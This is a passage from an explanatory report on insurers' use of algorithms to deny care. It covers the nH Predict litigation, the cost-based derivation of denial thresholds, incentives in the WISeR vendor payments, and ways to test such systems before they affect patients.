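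The mix of requests can also change the overall rate. Suppose an insurer refuses 5 percent of requests for nursing facilities and 35 percent of requests for rehabilitation facilities. If 80 of every 100 requests are for nursing facilities, it refuses 11 percent overall. If only 40 are, it refuses 23 percent, even though it treats each type of request as before. A shift that large is unlikely in two years, so the mix could explain some of the increase at UnitedHealthcare but probably not all of it.

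Denials also rose where naviHealth says it doesn't use the tool. The American Academy of Audiology reports that Humana denied 54 percent more requests for long-term care hospitals in 2022 than in 2020. If Druga is right that naviHealth uses nH Predict only for nursing facilities, the tool can't explain that increase. At CVS, the denial rate was stable while requests grew by 57.5 percent, so denials must have grown by roughly as much.

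These figures also count only refusals made before care began, whereas most of the dispute over nH Predict concerns patients already in a facility. An insurer could approve every admission, end every stay a week early, and still report a denial rate of zero by this measure.

A better test might be for an auditor to compare how often physicians approved similar nursing-facility referrals in the months before and after May 2023, when naviHealth stopped running nH Predict reports for prior authorization. If physicians approved them much more often after the reports stopped, and nothing else changed at the same time, the reports had probably influenced their decisions. No change would support UnitedHealth's account of prior authorization, but it would provide little evidence about continued stays.

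### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The estates of two patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, filed the *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) in federal court in Minnesota on the day STAT published its investigation. They asked to represent other members of UnitedHealth's plans. The amended complaint of April 2024 has eight plaintiffs.

Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth stopped covering his nursing-facility care on 20 July, after about two and a half weeks of physical therapy, even though his therapist's notes described paralysis and weakness. His family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. UnitedHealth admits covering his care from 1 to 20 July, but denies that it failed to review his records.

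Another plaintiff, Carol Clemens, went home in January 2024 after UnitedHealth ended her coverage. According to the plaintiffs, she still couldn't walk without help, fell three days later and then had a brain haemorrhage. An independent reviewer had rejected her appeal. Glennette Kell won her first appeal, but UnitedHealth had issued a second denial the day before that decision, and two weeks later the same reviewing organisation sided with the insurer.

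These accounts describe serious harm, but they don't establish what caused the denials. They omit the length of stay nH Predict forecast for Lokken, Clemens or Kell, so a reader can't tell whether coverage ended near the forecast day. The plaintiffs say staff refused requests for the forecasts because the information was proprietary, which UnitedHealth denies. The independent reviewer's decision in Clemens's case is some evidence that the denial met Medicare's rules, although reviewers can be wrong. The plaintiffs' best-known figure, a 90 percent error rate, is based on their allegation about how many denials are reversed, not on a test of the forecasts.

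In December 2023, two members of Humana plans brought a similar case in Kentucky. Barrows and Hagood's *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that Humana also used nH Predict to override patients' doctors. Three more patients joined them in the *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint*. Druga confirms that naviHealth works for other insurers but doesn't name them.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract and its duty of good faith under it. The company's coverage documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The main question is now whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, so either side could win whether or not the forecasts were accurate.

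UnitedHealth then asked the court to split discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, and to limit the first phase to whether the tool replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused in September 2025. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the court expected a split to cause delay and duplicated litigation.

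### The March 2026 order

The two sides still disagreed about what UnitedHealth had to produce. Elkins settled most of the dispute in an order dated 9 March (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| Design of nH Predict | Documents on how it works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether its purpose was to replace physicians' decisions; the developers' names | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
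| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to address post-acute claims, and on projected savings from those claims | General figures on the companies' value, revenue and profits |
| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline records since November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Review policies | Nursing-facility policies and training since January 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals |
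| Oversight | Documents from UnitedHealth's AI Review Board about nH Predict; government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Notices of non-coverage | Names of the staff involved in decisions for 300 members of the proposed class | Names of the thousands of staff involved in all such decisions |

The staff records matter most for the alleged 1 percent target. If the target existed, evaluation forms or disciplinary letters should mention it, so the allegation will look much weaker if the records don't. The starting dates also let the plaintiffs compare UnitedHealth's practices before and after July 2019, which the company had opposed.

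Elkins excluded the source code because she wasn't persuaded that it was relevant to a contract claim. That is reasonable in a case about who made the decisions, but it means the lawsuit may end without anyone checking whether the forecasts are accurate, which patients they fit badly, or whether the label reflects insurers' earlier decisions. Even if an expert can tell from a design document that the developers wanted to save money, the expert needs the data to find out what the model learned.

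Elkins also made no finding against UnitedHealth in the order, and she left open whether nH Predict makes coverage determinations, a question for later in the case. She did accept UnitedHealth's evidence, in Druga's declaration, that the company didn't use the tool for rehabilitation facilities or long-term care hospitals, because the plaintiffs had offered nothing to contradict it.

UnitedHealth had 21 days to comply but said it needed longer to collect records going back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. Elkins's *Scheduling Order* of 4 May 2026 extended some deadlines again, with the disciplinary records due last, on 20 May. Evidence exchanged in discovery doesn't automatically become public.

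The latest dispute is over damages. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs say that one measure of damages is the amount members overpaid in premiums, since they paid for reviews by clinicians and allegedly didn't get them. Elkins's *Scheduling Order* of 1 September 2026 allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. Damages based on premiums, however large, wouldn't measure what patients lost when their care ended.

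Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask the court to certify the class and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. On 18 September 2026, she told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines. That order is the latest filing in Georgetown Law's tracker of the case, and the court had not certified a class by then. Three of the patients who were themselves plaintiffs in April 2024, Carol Clemens, Frank Perry and William Hull, have since died, and their estates have replaced them.

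### Questions for an auditor

The lawsuit may settle who made the decisions. To judge whether nH Predict harms patients, an auditor with access to naviHealth's records would also need answers to these questions:

1. Whose stays did the developers train the tool on, who paid for them, and how many ended because an insurer stopped paying?
2. How widely do the stays that patients need vary around each forecast, and do coordinators see that range?
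3. How often does coverage end on the forecast day or just before it? A cluster there, like the one Werner and colleagues found on day 20 in traditional Medicare, would suggest that the forecast works as a limit.
4. When two patients are in the same condition, is a coordinator more likely to refer the one who has passed the forecast day?
5. Has any manager judged coordinators by length of stay, over how many patients, and with what consequences for those who missed the target?
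6. Can physicians see the forecast, how long do they spend on each case, and how often do they approve more days after a referral?
7. When a coordinator or physician departs from the forecast, does anyone have to justify it, and does the next forecast take account of the patient's slower recovery?
8. Among patients who were equally ill on the day of the review, how did those who lost coverage fare over the next 90 days compared with those who kept it, in falls, readmissions, deaths and ability to live at home?

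## Setting denial thresholds and vendor pay

An insurer with a well-chosen label still has to decide which scores lead to a refusal. It may also hire another company to review requests, and that company may earn more when it refuses more. Either the choice of threshold or the way the company is paid can cancel the benefit of a good label.

### Deriving a threshold from the cost of mistakes

Suppose a model estimates p, the chance that a patient needs a $5,000 procedure, and its estimates are accurate for every group. If the insurer approves the request, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at a cost of A. If it refuses, it makes a mistake with probability p, at a cost of D. On average, approving does less damage when

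(1 − p) × A < p × D, which means p > A ÷ (A + D)

Here A is the $5,000 spent on a procedure that does nothing. Suppose a patient who needs the procedure and goes without it loses health worth $20,000. Denying the request saves $5,000, so D is $15,000. The threshold is 5,000 ÷ 20,000, so the insurer should approve every request where the chance that the patient needs the procedure is more than 25 percent.

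Now suppose the insurer counts only its own bills, not the patient's loss. If each wrongly refused patient later needs treatment that costs the insurer $6,250, D falls to $1,250 and the threshold rises to 80 percent. The insurer now also refuses everyone between 25 and 80 percent, although the model hasn't changed. If the later treatment costs less than $5,000, or another payer covers it, the insurer saves money by refusing everybody.

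Unneeded procedures can also injure people. Adding $1,000 to A for that risk raises the first threshold only from 25 to 29 percent.

Any denial threshold implies a price on a patient's health, and an auditor can work out that price. Many people will dislike stating one, and the invented hospital's specification avoided doing so by setting fixed limits on harm. But refusing every request below 95 percent makes sense only if a wrong refusal costs about $263 (5,000 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95). Whoever chose that threshold should have to defend that figure.

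An insurer must also pay for care that meets its coverage rules, however unlikely the request looked at first. A safer use of the threshold is to decide which requests the software approves immediately and which ones a person reviews. Suppose a review costs $125, and reviewers catch every unneeded procedure but wrongly refuse 10 percent of the needed ones. Immediate approval and review then have equal expected costs when

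(1 − p) × 5,000 = 125 + p × 0.10 × 15,000

The solution is p = 75 percent. An insurer that treats a wrong refusal as costing nothing would review every request with p below 97.5 percent. An insurer that counts the $5,000 saved by a wrong refusal as a gain would review every request.

### EviCore's adjustable threshold

EviCore, owned by the insurer Cigna, reviews requests for care on behalf of health plans that cover about 100 million people. In 2024, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum, a business news service, published an investigation of EviCore based on internal documents and dozens of interviews, nearly all of them anonymous. Former employees said that EviCore's software scores each request for its chance of approval. The software can approve requests, but it sends doubtful ones to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue a denial.

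Five former employees said that EviCore could adjust the software to send more requests to reviewers. Some insiders called it "the dial". The company could get fewer denials by reviewing only requests that scored below 75 percent, or more denials by reviewing everything below 95 percent.

Suppose 300 of every 1,000 requests score between 75 and 95 percent, with an average of 85 percent. If the scores are accurate, raising the threshold from 75 to 95 percent produces about 45 more refusals. Some or all of these may be correct, since reviewers may have caught procedures that the software would have approved. We can't tell from the scores, because they predict whether EviCore will approve a request, not whether the patient needs the care.

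In a statement for EviCore, a Cigna spokesperson said the company used algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce paperwork. EviCore also said it bases its decisions solely on its medical guidelines, which it interprets the same way for every client. Even if all of this is true, the threshold could still affect denials, just as coordinators' referrals can in nursing-facility reviews. EviCore added that the teams who develop algorithms and negotiate contracts work separately from reviewers. That may shield reviewers from sales pressure, but it doesn't separate the people who control the threshold from the people who sell the contracts.

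Former employees said EviCore sent more cases to review when its savings looked too small to justify a contract, sometimes without the client's knowledge, and approved more when doctors or employers complained. These reasons for moving the threshold are more troubling than the threshold itself, because neither has anything to do with how much a mistake would harm a patient. One former employee said Aetna and Cigna had asked for "high touch" plans, which send more cases to review. Aetna didn't directly address this but said it never automates medical-necessity denials, and Cigna didn't respond on this point.

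Extra reviews can also make each review less accurate by leaving reviewers less time per case. Gail Miller, a doctor who worked at EviCore in 2018, said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour. In the example above, if hurried reviewers wrongly refuse 20 percent of needed procedures instead of 10, the best threshold for review falls from 75 to 61 percent. An insurer that raises the threshold without hiring more reviewers may therefore be moving it in the wrong direction.

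### How WISeR pays its vendors

WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, uses six technology companies, one in each pilot state. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, pays them a share of the spending that their refusals avert. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the calculation:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier

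The benchmark is an estimate of what Medicare avoids paying when a service is denied. CMS usually takes the state's average Medicare payment over the previous 12 months for visits that included the service, updates it to current prices, and leaves out the patient's share. The average includes most other items billed for the same day, so the vendor can also earn a share of those charges by refusing one procedure. If a change in the law or in Medicare's payment policy makes last year's claims unrepresentative, CMS can temporarily use claims from after the change.

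The discount removes savings that Medicare would have made anyway. It equals the share of that service's claims that Medicare's regional contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. If they refused 3 percent, CMS reduces the benchmark by 3 percent.

The May 2026 guide sets the payment rate at 25 percent for every service and location. Some accounts give a lower figure, such as the "as much as 20 percent" that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, once reported. The quality multiplier is 100 percent for vendors that earn at least 85 percent of the available quality points, 95 percent for those that earn 60 to 84 percent, and 90 percent for the rest, including any that earn no points.

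With a $5,000 benchmark, a 3 percent discount and a top quality score, the vendor earns $5,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 = $1,212.50 for a refusal and nothing for an approval.

Doctors may skip prior authorization and provide the service first. The vendor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. If the vendor refuses the claim, it earns the same percentage of the actual bill instead of the benchmark.

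### What a wrong denial is worth

Ignoring the discount, a vendor with a contract like WISeR's but a 15 percent rate would earn $750 for refusing a $5,000 service, or $675 after the largest quality cut. If the refusal was wrong and has a 20 percent chance of reversal, the vendor can expect to earn 0.80 × $675 = $540 before handling costs. The table varies the chance of reversal and adds WISeR's actual rate.

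| Chance of reversal | Expected payment at 15% | Expected payment at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $675 | $1,125 |
| 20% | $540 | $900 |
| 50% | $338 | $563 |
| 80% | $135 | $225 |
| 100% | $0 | $0 |

Before handling costs, the vendor earns more from a wrong denial than from a correct approval unless the denial is certain to be reversed. If extra reviews and phone calls cost the vendor an average of $100 per wrong denial, wrong denials remain profitable until the chance of reversal reaches 85 percent at the lower rate and 91 percent at the higher one.

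WISeR's rules make some refusals hard to reverse. A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes, and the vendor loses its payment if it approves a resubmission made within 120 days. But no one can appeal to Medicare until a provider has performed the service despite the refusal, billed for it, and had the claim denied, so a patient who goes without the service cannot appeal.

The 120-day limit also leaves a gap. CMS treats a request made after that limit as new, and its rule for recovering payments from vendors covers only successful appeals. As the guide is written, a vendor that denies a request in January and approves the same request in June would apparently keep its payment for the January denial, even though Medicare ends up paying for the service.

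A vendor may also refuse a request because of a technical error or missing documents. If the doctor never resubmits, the vendor can earn the same payment as it would for refusing a useless procedure. Medicare spends less in both cases, but the first refusal may not have avoided any waste.

### CMS's case for the payment rule

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that several safeguards discourage wrong denials. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, and the requesting doctor can ask to discuss it with a clinician when resubmitting. CMS audits whether decisions follow Medicare's coverage rules, which WISeR doesn't change. CMS pays the vendor only once per patient and service, however often a doctor resubmits, and takes the payment back if an appeal succeeds. Vendors bear the cost of handling resubmissions, so a careless refusal can create unpaid work for them. CMS's *WISeR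 Model Frequently Asked Questions* adds that CMS may terminate a vendor with a high rate of inaccurate decisions.

The services on the list also give CMS some reason for concern. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites its earlier programme of prior authorization for repeated, non-emergency ambulance trips. An evaluation found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. This is good evidence that Medicare can safely require approval for some services. It is weaker evidence for the safety of the payment rule, because CMS describes paying reviewers a share of averted spending as a novel approach.

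Clinician review is the strongest of these protections against a software error, but the vendor that supplies the clinician also collects the fee for a refusal. Paying once per patient prevents a vendor from earning three fees for three refusals, but the vendor still earns a fee for the first. The cost of resubmissions matters only when doctors resubmit, and a small clinic with no spare staff may give up. Refusals for that clinic's patients are then the most profitable.

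The quality cut only partly deters wrong denials. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 payable denials worth $750 each, for a total of $7.5 million. It then adds 1,000 wrong denials, and doctors get 200 of them reversed. If its quality multiplier falls from 100 to 95 percent, it receives 10,800 × $750 × 0.95, or about $7.7 million, a gain of $195,000. If the multiplier falls to 90 percent, it loses $210,000. The multiplier can't fall below 90 percent, so to deter a vendor already at that level, CMS would have to rely on withholding payments or ending the contract. The score also covers more than accuracy, so a vendor could offset some wrong denials by answering quickly.

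CMS is also introducing an exemption for reliable doctors and clinics. A provider that submits at least 10 requests and wins approval for 90 percent of them can skip review for at least a year. This should spare many patients a wait, but it also leaves the vendor with no denials to charge for at exempt clinics. A vendor that refuses 11 percent of a clinic's requests for a $5,000 service keeps the clinic under review and, at the 25 percent rate, earns an average of about $137 per request before any reversals or discount. CMS should check for clinics whose approval rates fall just short of 90 percent.

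### Denials and delays in the released records

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for documents about the pilot. The first large release, in September, contained about 1,000 pages. According to EFF (2026), two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington State, refused more than it approved. One request waited 83 days for an answer that CMS expects within three days.

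In October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced another 800 pages of records. These included letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes the letters in detail.

| Vendor | What CMS wrote | Vendor's written reply |
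|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were awaiting decision letters, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to providers or patients | The problems were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions | None in the release |
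| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal had missed an extended deadline | None in the release |

CMS demanded a corrective-action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payments. EFF reports that CMS also required a plan from Virtix. CMS was therefore enforcing its rules, at least against missed deadlines and missing letters. Many of the failures came from a rushed start. Innovaccer planned to approve every request until its software was ready, though it had no reason to do so under the payment rule.

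The evidence of delay is stronger than the evidence of wrong denials, because delays can be proven with dates. Hanson cites an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association in which 16 hospitals reported waits of four to eight weeks for approval alone, when they had previously completed the procedures in about two weeks. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who gets regular spinal injections for back pain. He learned of the new requirement only when he reached the clinic in February, and spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one injection.

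The payment rule gives vendors little reason to prevent delay, though it doesn't reward delay directly. A vendor must pay staff to process requests it will approve, and its only reward for approving them faster is avoiding a lower quality score or a penalty from CMS.

The denial counts can't show how many refusals were correct. To find out, someone would have to compare each patient's records with Medicare's criteria. Some of the 20,000 refusals may have concerned useless procedures, others missing paperwork, and others care that the patients needed. Doctors may have resubmitted some of the requests successfully. As Hanson notes, the letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care.

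A system's measured denial rate depends on whether denials are counted before or after physician review. *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), from Georgetown University's Medicare Policy Initiative, cites a *Washington Post* report that about 62 percent of requests in Texas received initial approval, and that the total rose to 84 percent after physicians reviewed the others. Counting first responses would therefore give a denial rate of about 38 percent, compared with 16 percent after review. These figures cover only a short period in one state.

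A high denial rate also doesn't prove that the payment rule caused it. Medicare's regional contractors already review requests for certain outpatient procedures, and Medicare reimburses their review costs. *Is WISeR Wise?*, by the consulting firm PYA, reports that the contractors approved just under 75 percent of 207,000 requests in fiscal year 2023, and that an audit found 99 percent of their decisions accurate. So reviewers with no share of the savings can refuse about a quarter of requests, apparently with few errors. Virtix denied requests at about twice that rate or more, but it reviewed different services during a chaotic launch.

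Independent clinicians could replace much of this guesswork by auditing a random 400 of the 20,000 refusals, which would let them estimate the share that broke Medicare's rules to within about five percentage points. Some cases would still be hard to judge. ProPublica asked four cardiology experts about an Ohio man who died after EviCore twice refused him a heart catheter examination. Three thought the examination was appropriate, and the fourth would have started with the cheaper stress test that EviCore eventually approved. An audit should report such disagreements separately from clear mistakes.

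### The dispute in Congress

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that WISeR is a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Democrats then introduced a resolution to repeal it. The Senate rejected the attempt in July in a 46 to 50 party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

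The pilot has opponents in both parties. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running until at least 11 December. The next spending bill could stop it, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

CMS has also said it may add companies, regions and services to the pilot. EFF found a June 2025 planning document in which air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans were under consideration. A wrong denial or a long wait for these could harm patients far more than it would for most of the services now in the pilot.

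### Other ways to pay a vendor

The table compares what a vendor gains by refusing a $5,000 request instead of approving it, before reversals, discounts and handling costs.

| Contract | Gain from refusing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee per request | $0 | Rewards hurried reviews |
| Payment for the cost of reviews | $0 | Gives little reason to work efficiently |
| 15% of averted spending | $750 | Rewards refusals that nobody reverses |
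| 25% of averted spending, as in WISeR | $1,250 | The same, more strongly |
| Vendor pays claims from a fixed budget and keeps the surplus | $5,000 | The same, more strongly still |
| Flat fee with penalties for errors | Depends on whether the refusal is correct | Needs frequent, independent audits |

EviCore's contracts have used both flat fees and fixed budgets. In ProPublica's example of a fixed budget, an insurer that spends $10 million a year on MRI scans hands responsibility for that spending to EviCore, which keeps whatever it doesn't spend or splits it with the insurer. A former executive said these contracts had far higher profit margins.

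A flat fee removes the vendor's direct reward for denying requests, but the vendor still needs its client to renew the contract. If the client judges it by savings, the vendor has a reason to raise the threshold, as former employees say EviCore did. The fee should also cover every request the vendor receives, because a fee for each manual review would reward the vendor for sending more requests to reviewers.

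A vendor can be penalized for both wrong approvals and wrong refusals if auditors check random samples of each kind of decision, including refusals that nobody appealed. Equal penalties would lead the vendor to refuse any request with less than a 50 percent chance of being needed. In the first example, a wrong refusal costs three times as much as a wrong approval, so the penalties should have the same ratio. A vendor that pays $3,000 for each wrong refusal an auditor finds and $1,000 for each wrong approval has a reason to use the 25 percent threshold.

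It would be simpler to stop paying vendors for denials than to add penalties to a contract that still pays them a share of savings. At WISeR's rate, the wrong denial with a 20 percent chance of reversal is worth $900 to the vendor. If auditors check one denial in 20, the penalty for each wrong one they find would have to exceed $18,000 to cancel that gain.

A vendor on a flat fee might approve everything to save effort, and Medicare would then pay for a review that catches no waste. Penalties for wrong approvals address that, but nobody has tested whether they would work as well as a share of savings. The WISeR pilot can't currently test this because all six vendors have the same payment rate. If CMS adds regions, it could randomly assign some to a flat fee with audits and compare spending, errors and patients' health.

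## Testing the whole system before it affects patients

Even with a good label, a defensible threshold and a flat fee, a system can make bad decisions if the software misreads a diagnosis code or if the doctor who should catch its mistakes has only seconds per case. An audit of past labels won't find such faults, so an organisation has to test the model together with its data feeds, letters and staff. The table lists five trials in the order to run them, and only the last changes anyone's care.

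| Trial | What it can detect | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run on the existing caseload | Who would lose care, how much, and coding errors | A few weeks of analysts' time | Faults in live data; whether each change is right |
| Silent running on live cases | Late or missing data, crashes, unexpected numbers of denials | Months of running two systems | How staff and patients respond |
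| Blinded chart review | Proposed denials that break the coverage rules | Clinicians' time | Needs that nobody recorded |
| Reviewers with and without the model's advice | Whether people catch the model's mistakes | Reviewers' time, and a panel to settle the right answers | Fatigue and pressure over months |
| Limited randomized or staggered rollout | Effects on health, waiting times and workload | Some patients bear the risk | Rare harms |

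### Running the model on the existing caseload

In a caseload run, analysts apply the new system to everyone who already receives care and compare the results with what those people get now. Arkansas seems to have skipped this step when it changed how it allocated home care.

ARChoices, part of Arkansas's Medicaid programme, pays for aides who help elderly and disabled people with tasks such as bathing and eating. Nurses decided how many hours each person received until January 2016, when the state switched to a formula called Resource Utilization Groups. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says federal officials had approved ARChoices on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a briefing by lawyers who sued the state, nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but the formula then put each person into one of 23 groups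 with fixed weekly hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition hadn't improved.

The department could have foreseen these cuts. Nurses had used the same questionnaire since 2013 while still setting hours themselves, so by late 2015 the state probably had both the formula's inputs and the current hours for many recipients. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led the litigation, says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that the state had not projected the size of the cuts, and that for more than a year and a half nobody on its staff could explain how the formula worked.

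The next table shows what a caseload run could have found. The figures on hours come from Legal Aid, which drew partly on the state's statements in court. The coding errors became known during and after a federal trial.

| Check | What Arkansas could have found |
|---|---|
| Count the people who would lose hours | 47 percent of recipients, about 4,000 people |
| Measure the losses among those with the most care | Most of the roughly 100 people who came to Legal Aid had received 40 hours or more and lost 20 to 60 percent |
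| See whether anyone reaches the top of the scale | The maximum was 81 hours a week, but nobody had qualified for it by September 2016 |
| Recalculate some cases independently | The software used a version of the formula that ignored diabetes problems |
| Add and remove each listed condition | The software miscoded cerebral palsy, which affected hundreds of people |
| Change one answer by one step | Some people would gain or lose dozens of hours a month |

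The state found the 47 percent figure in its own review in May 2016, four months after launch. The figure doesn't prove the cuts were wrong. Officials argued that nurses had been inconsistent and said many people had gained hours. A caseload run identifies the people whose care would change most, and clinicians then have to read their files.

The coding errors are harder to defend. During the trial, Brant Fries, who helped develop the formula, recalculated one plaintiff's result and got a different answer than the state's software had produced. He later reported that leaving out diabetes had disadvantaged about 19 percent of recipients, although he didn't consider it an error, because New York used the same version. The software company accepted that the cerebral palsy coding was its mistake. A tester could have found both problems in an afternoon by inventing one patient with each condition,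 working out the correct group by hand, and comparing it with the software's result. Appeals were a poor substitute for this testing, since of the 196 people who had appealed at one point, nine won.

Testers doing a caseload run should also check the records behind the formula. Legal Aid says Arkansas admitted in court that it had lost the data it used to set the hours for each group. In Idaho, families gained access to a similar system through a lawsuit. Their lawyer, Eppink (2023), told a Senate committee that the state had built the system from corrupt data and inputs it had never validated.

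The Arkansas courts ruled mainly on whether the state had given proper notice, so their decisions are weak evidence of the formula's accuracy. Legal Aid won a federal case in November 2016. Seven recipients then sued in state court, alleging that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*). In May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly.

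*Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers, says the system that replaced the formula found 30 percent of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. The state later settled another lawsuit over home-care cuts for $460,000, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas (2023). Running the programme's caseload through the new system would have revealed the 30 percent figure before anyone lost an aide.

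### Silent running on live cases

By the time analysts test a model on last year's cases, every diagnosis and assessment has arrived, but some are still missing at the time of a real decision. Suppose hospital notes arrive late for 30 percent of patients, and the model proposes to deny 4 percent of requests that have notes and 14 percent of those that don't. A test on last year's cases would predict a denial rate of 4 percent. The live rate would be 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 14 = 7 percent, and the extra denials would result from late notes rather than the patients' health.

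Silent running reveals this, because the model scores live cases while its output stays hidden from decision-makers. It also tests a length-of-stay forecast more fairly, because a coordinator who can't see the model's 17-day prediction for Mrs. Ortega can't steer her discharge towards day 17. But the plan's existing reviews will still end some stays early.

Agreement with current reviewers is a poor pass mark, because a model can agree with them 95 percent of the time partly by repeating their mistakes. The disagreements are more useful, because clinicians can use them to choose which charts to read.

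The trial has to last long enough to produce a usable number of proposed denials. If the model would deny 5 percent of requests, it must score about 1,180 to produce 59 denials. Staff should also decide in advance what to do if the hidden output suggests that someone is in danger. This will seldom matter for a model that only proposes denials, but a care-management score might identify a patient whom a nurse should call that day.

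### Blinded chart review of proposed denials

Silent running produces a list of denials that the model proposed but nobody carried out. Clinicians can then review the charts for a random sample of them, as in an audit of past records, but this time without knowing what the model proposed or what the insurer decided. The sample should also include an equal number of proposed approvals, or the clinicians will guess that the model proposed denying every request. They should use only information that was available on the day of the decision.

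With 59 charts of each kind, two readers per chart and 30 minutes per reading, the review takes 118 hours. At $150 an hour it costs $17,700, plus the pay of a third clinician who settles disagreements.

ProPublica describes a refusal that such a review might have caught. Nick van Terheyden's persistent bone pain, which a clinician reading his chart would have seen, led his doctor to suspect a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the $350 blood test. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer later decided that the test had been necessary.

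A chart review can't show whether the insurer's own staff would have stopped a wrong refusal.

### Testing human review as a safeguard

Having a clinician make the final decision protects patients only if clinicians reject a model's bad advice. Insurers often cite this safeguard when people raise concerns about a model, but at the hospital that used the cost-based risk score, doctors' choices were hardly better than random selection.

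*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite their training and their freedom to ignore the advice.

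The trial was small, and diagnosing a patient differs from checking a request against coverage rules. Both groups also had access to AI, so the trial compared bad advice with good advice. An insurer needs to know how its reviewers perform without any advice.

An organization can measure how the model's recommendations affect reviewers by collecting past requests that an independent panel has judged, then deciding at random whether each reviewer sees the recommendation. Suppose 200 of these requests should be approved but the model recommends refusing them. Reviewers refuse 10 of the 100 they see without the recommendation and 22 of the 100 they see with it. The recommendation has raised wrong refusals by 12 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 2 to 22. If the model makes 50 such mistakes in every 1,000 requests, reviewers who see its recommendations will wrongly refuse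 11 of those 50 instead of 5.

Reviewers will grow suspicious if the advice is wrong far more often than in their ordinary work. To include 100 wrong recommendations while keeping them to one case in ten, the test needs 1,000 cases. Reviewers should also work at their normal speed. A former EviCore doctor described a rate of 15 decisions an hour, or four minutes each, so a test that allows half an hour per case would reveal little about how reviewers perform on the job. At 15 an hour, the 1,000 cases would take about 67 hours.

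Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags pairs that aren't on an approved list. In March 2023, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, whereas spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months.

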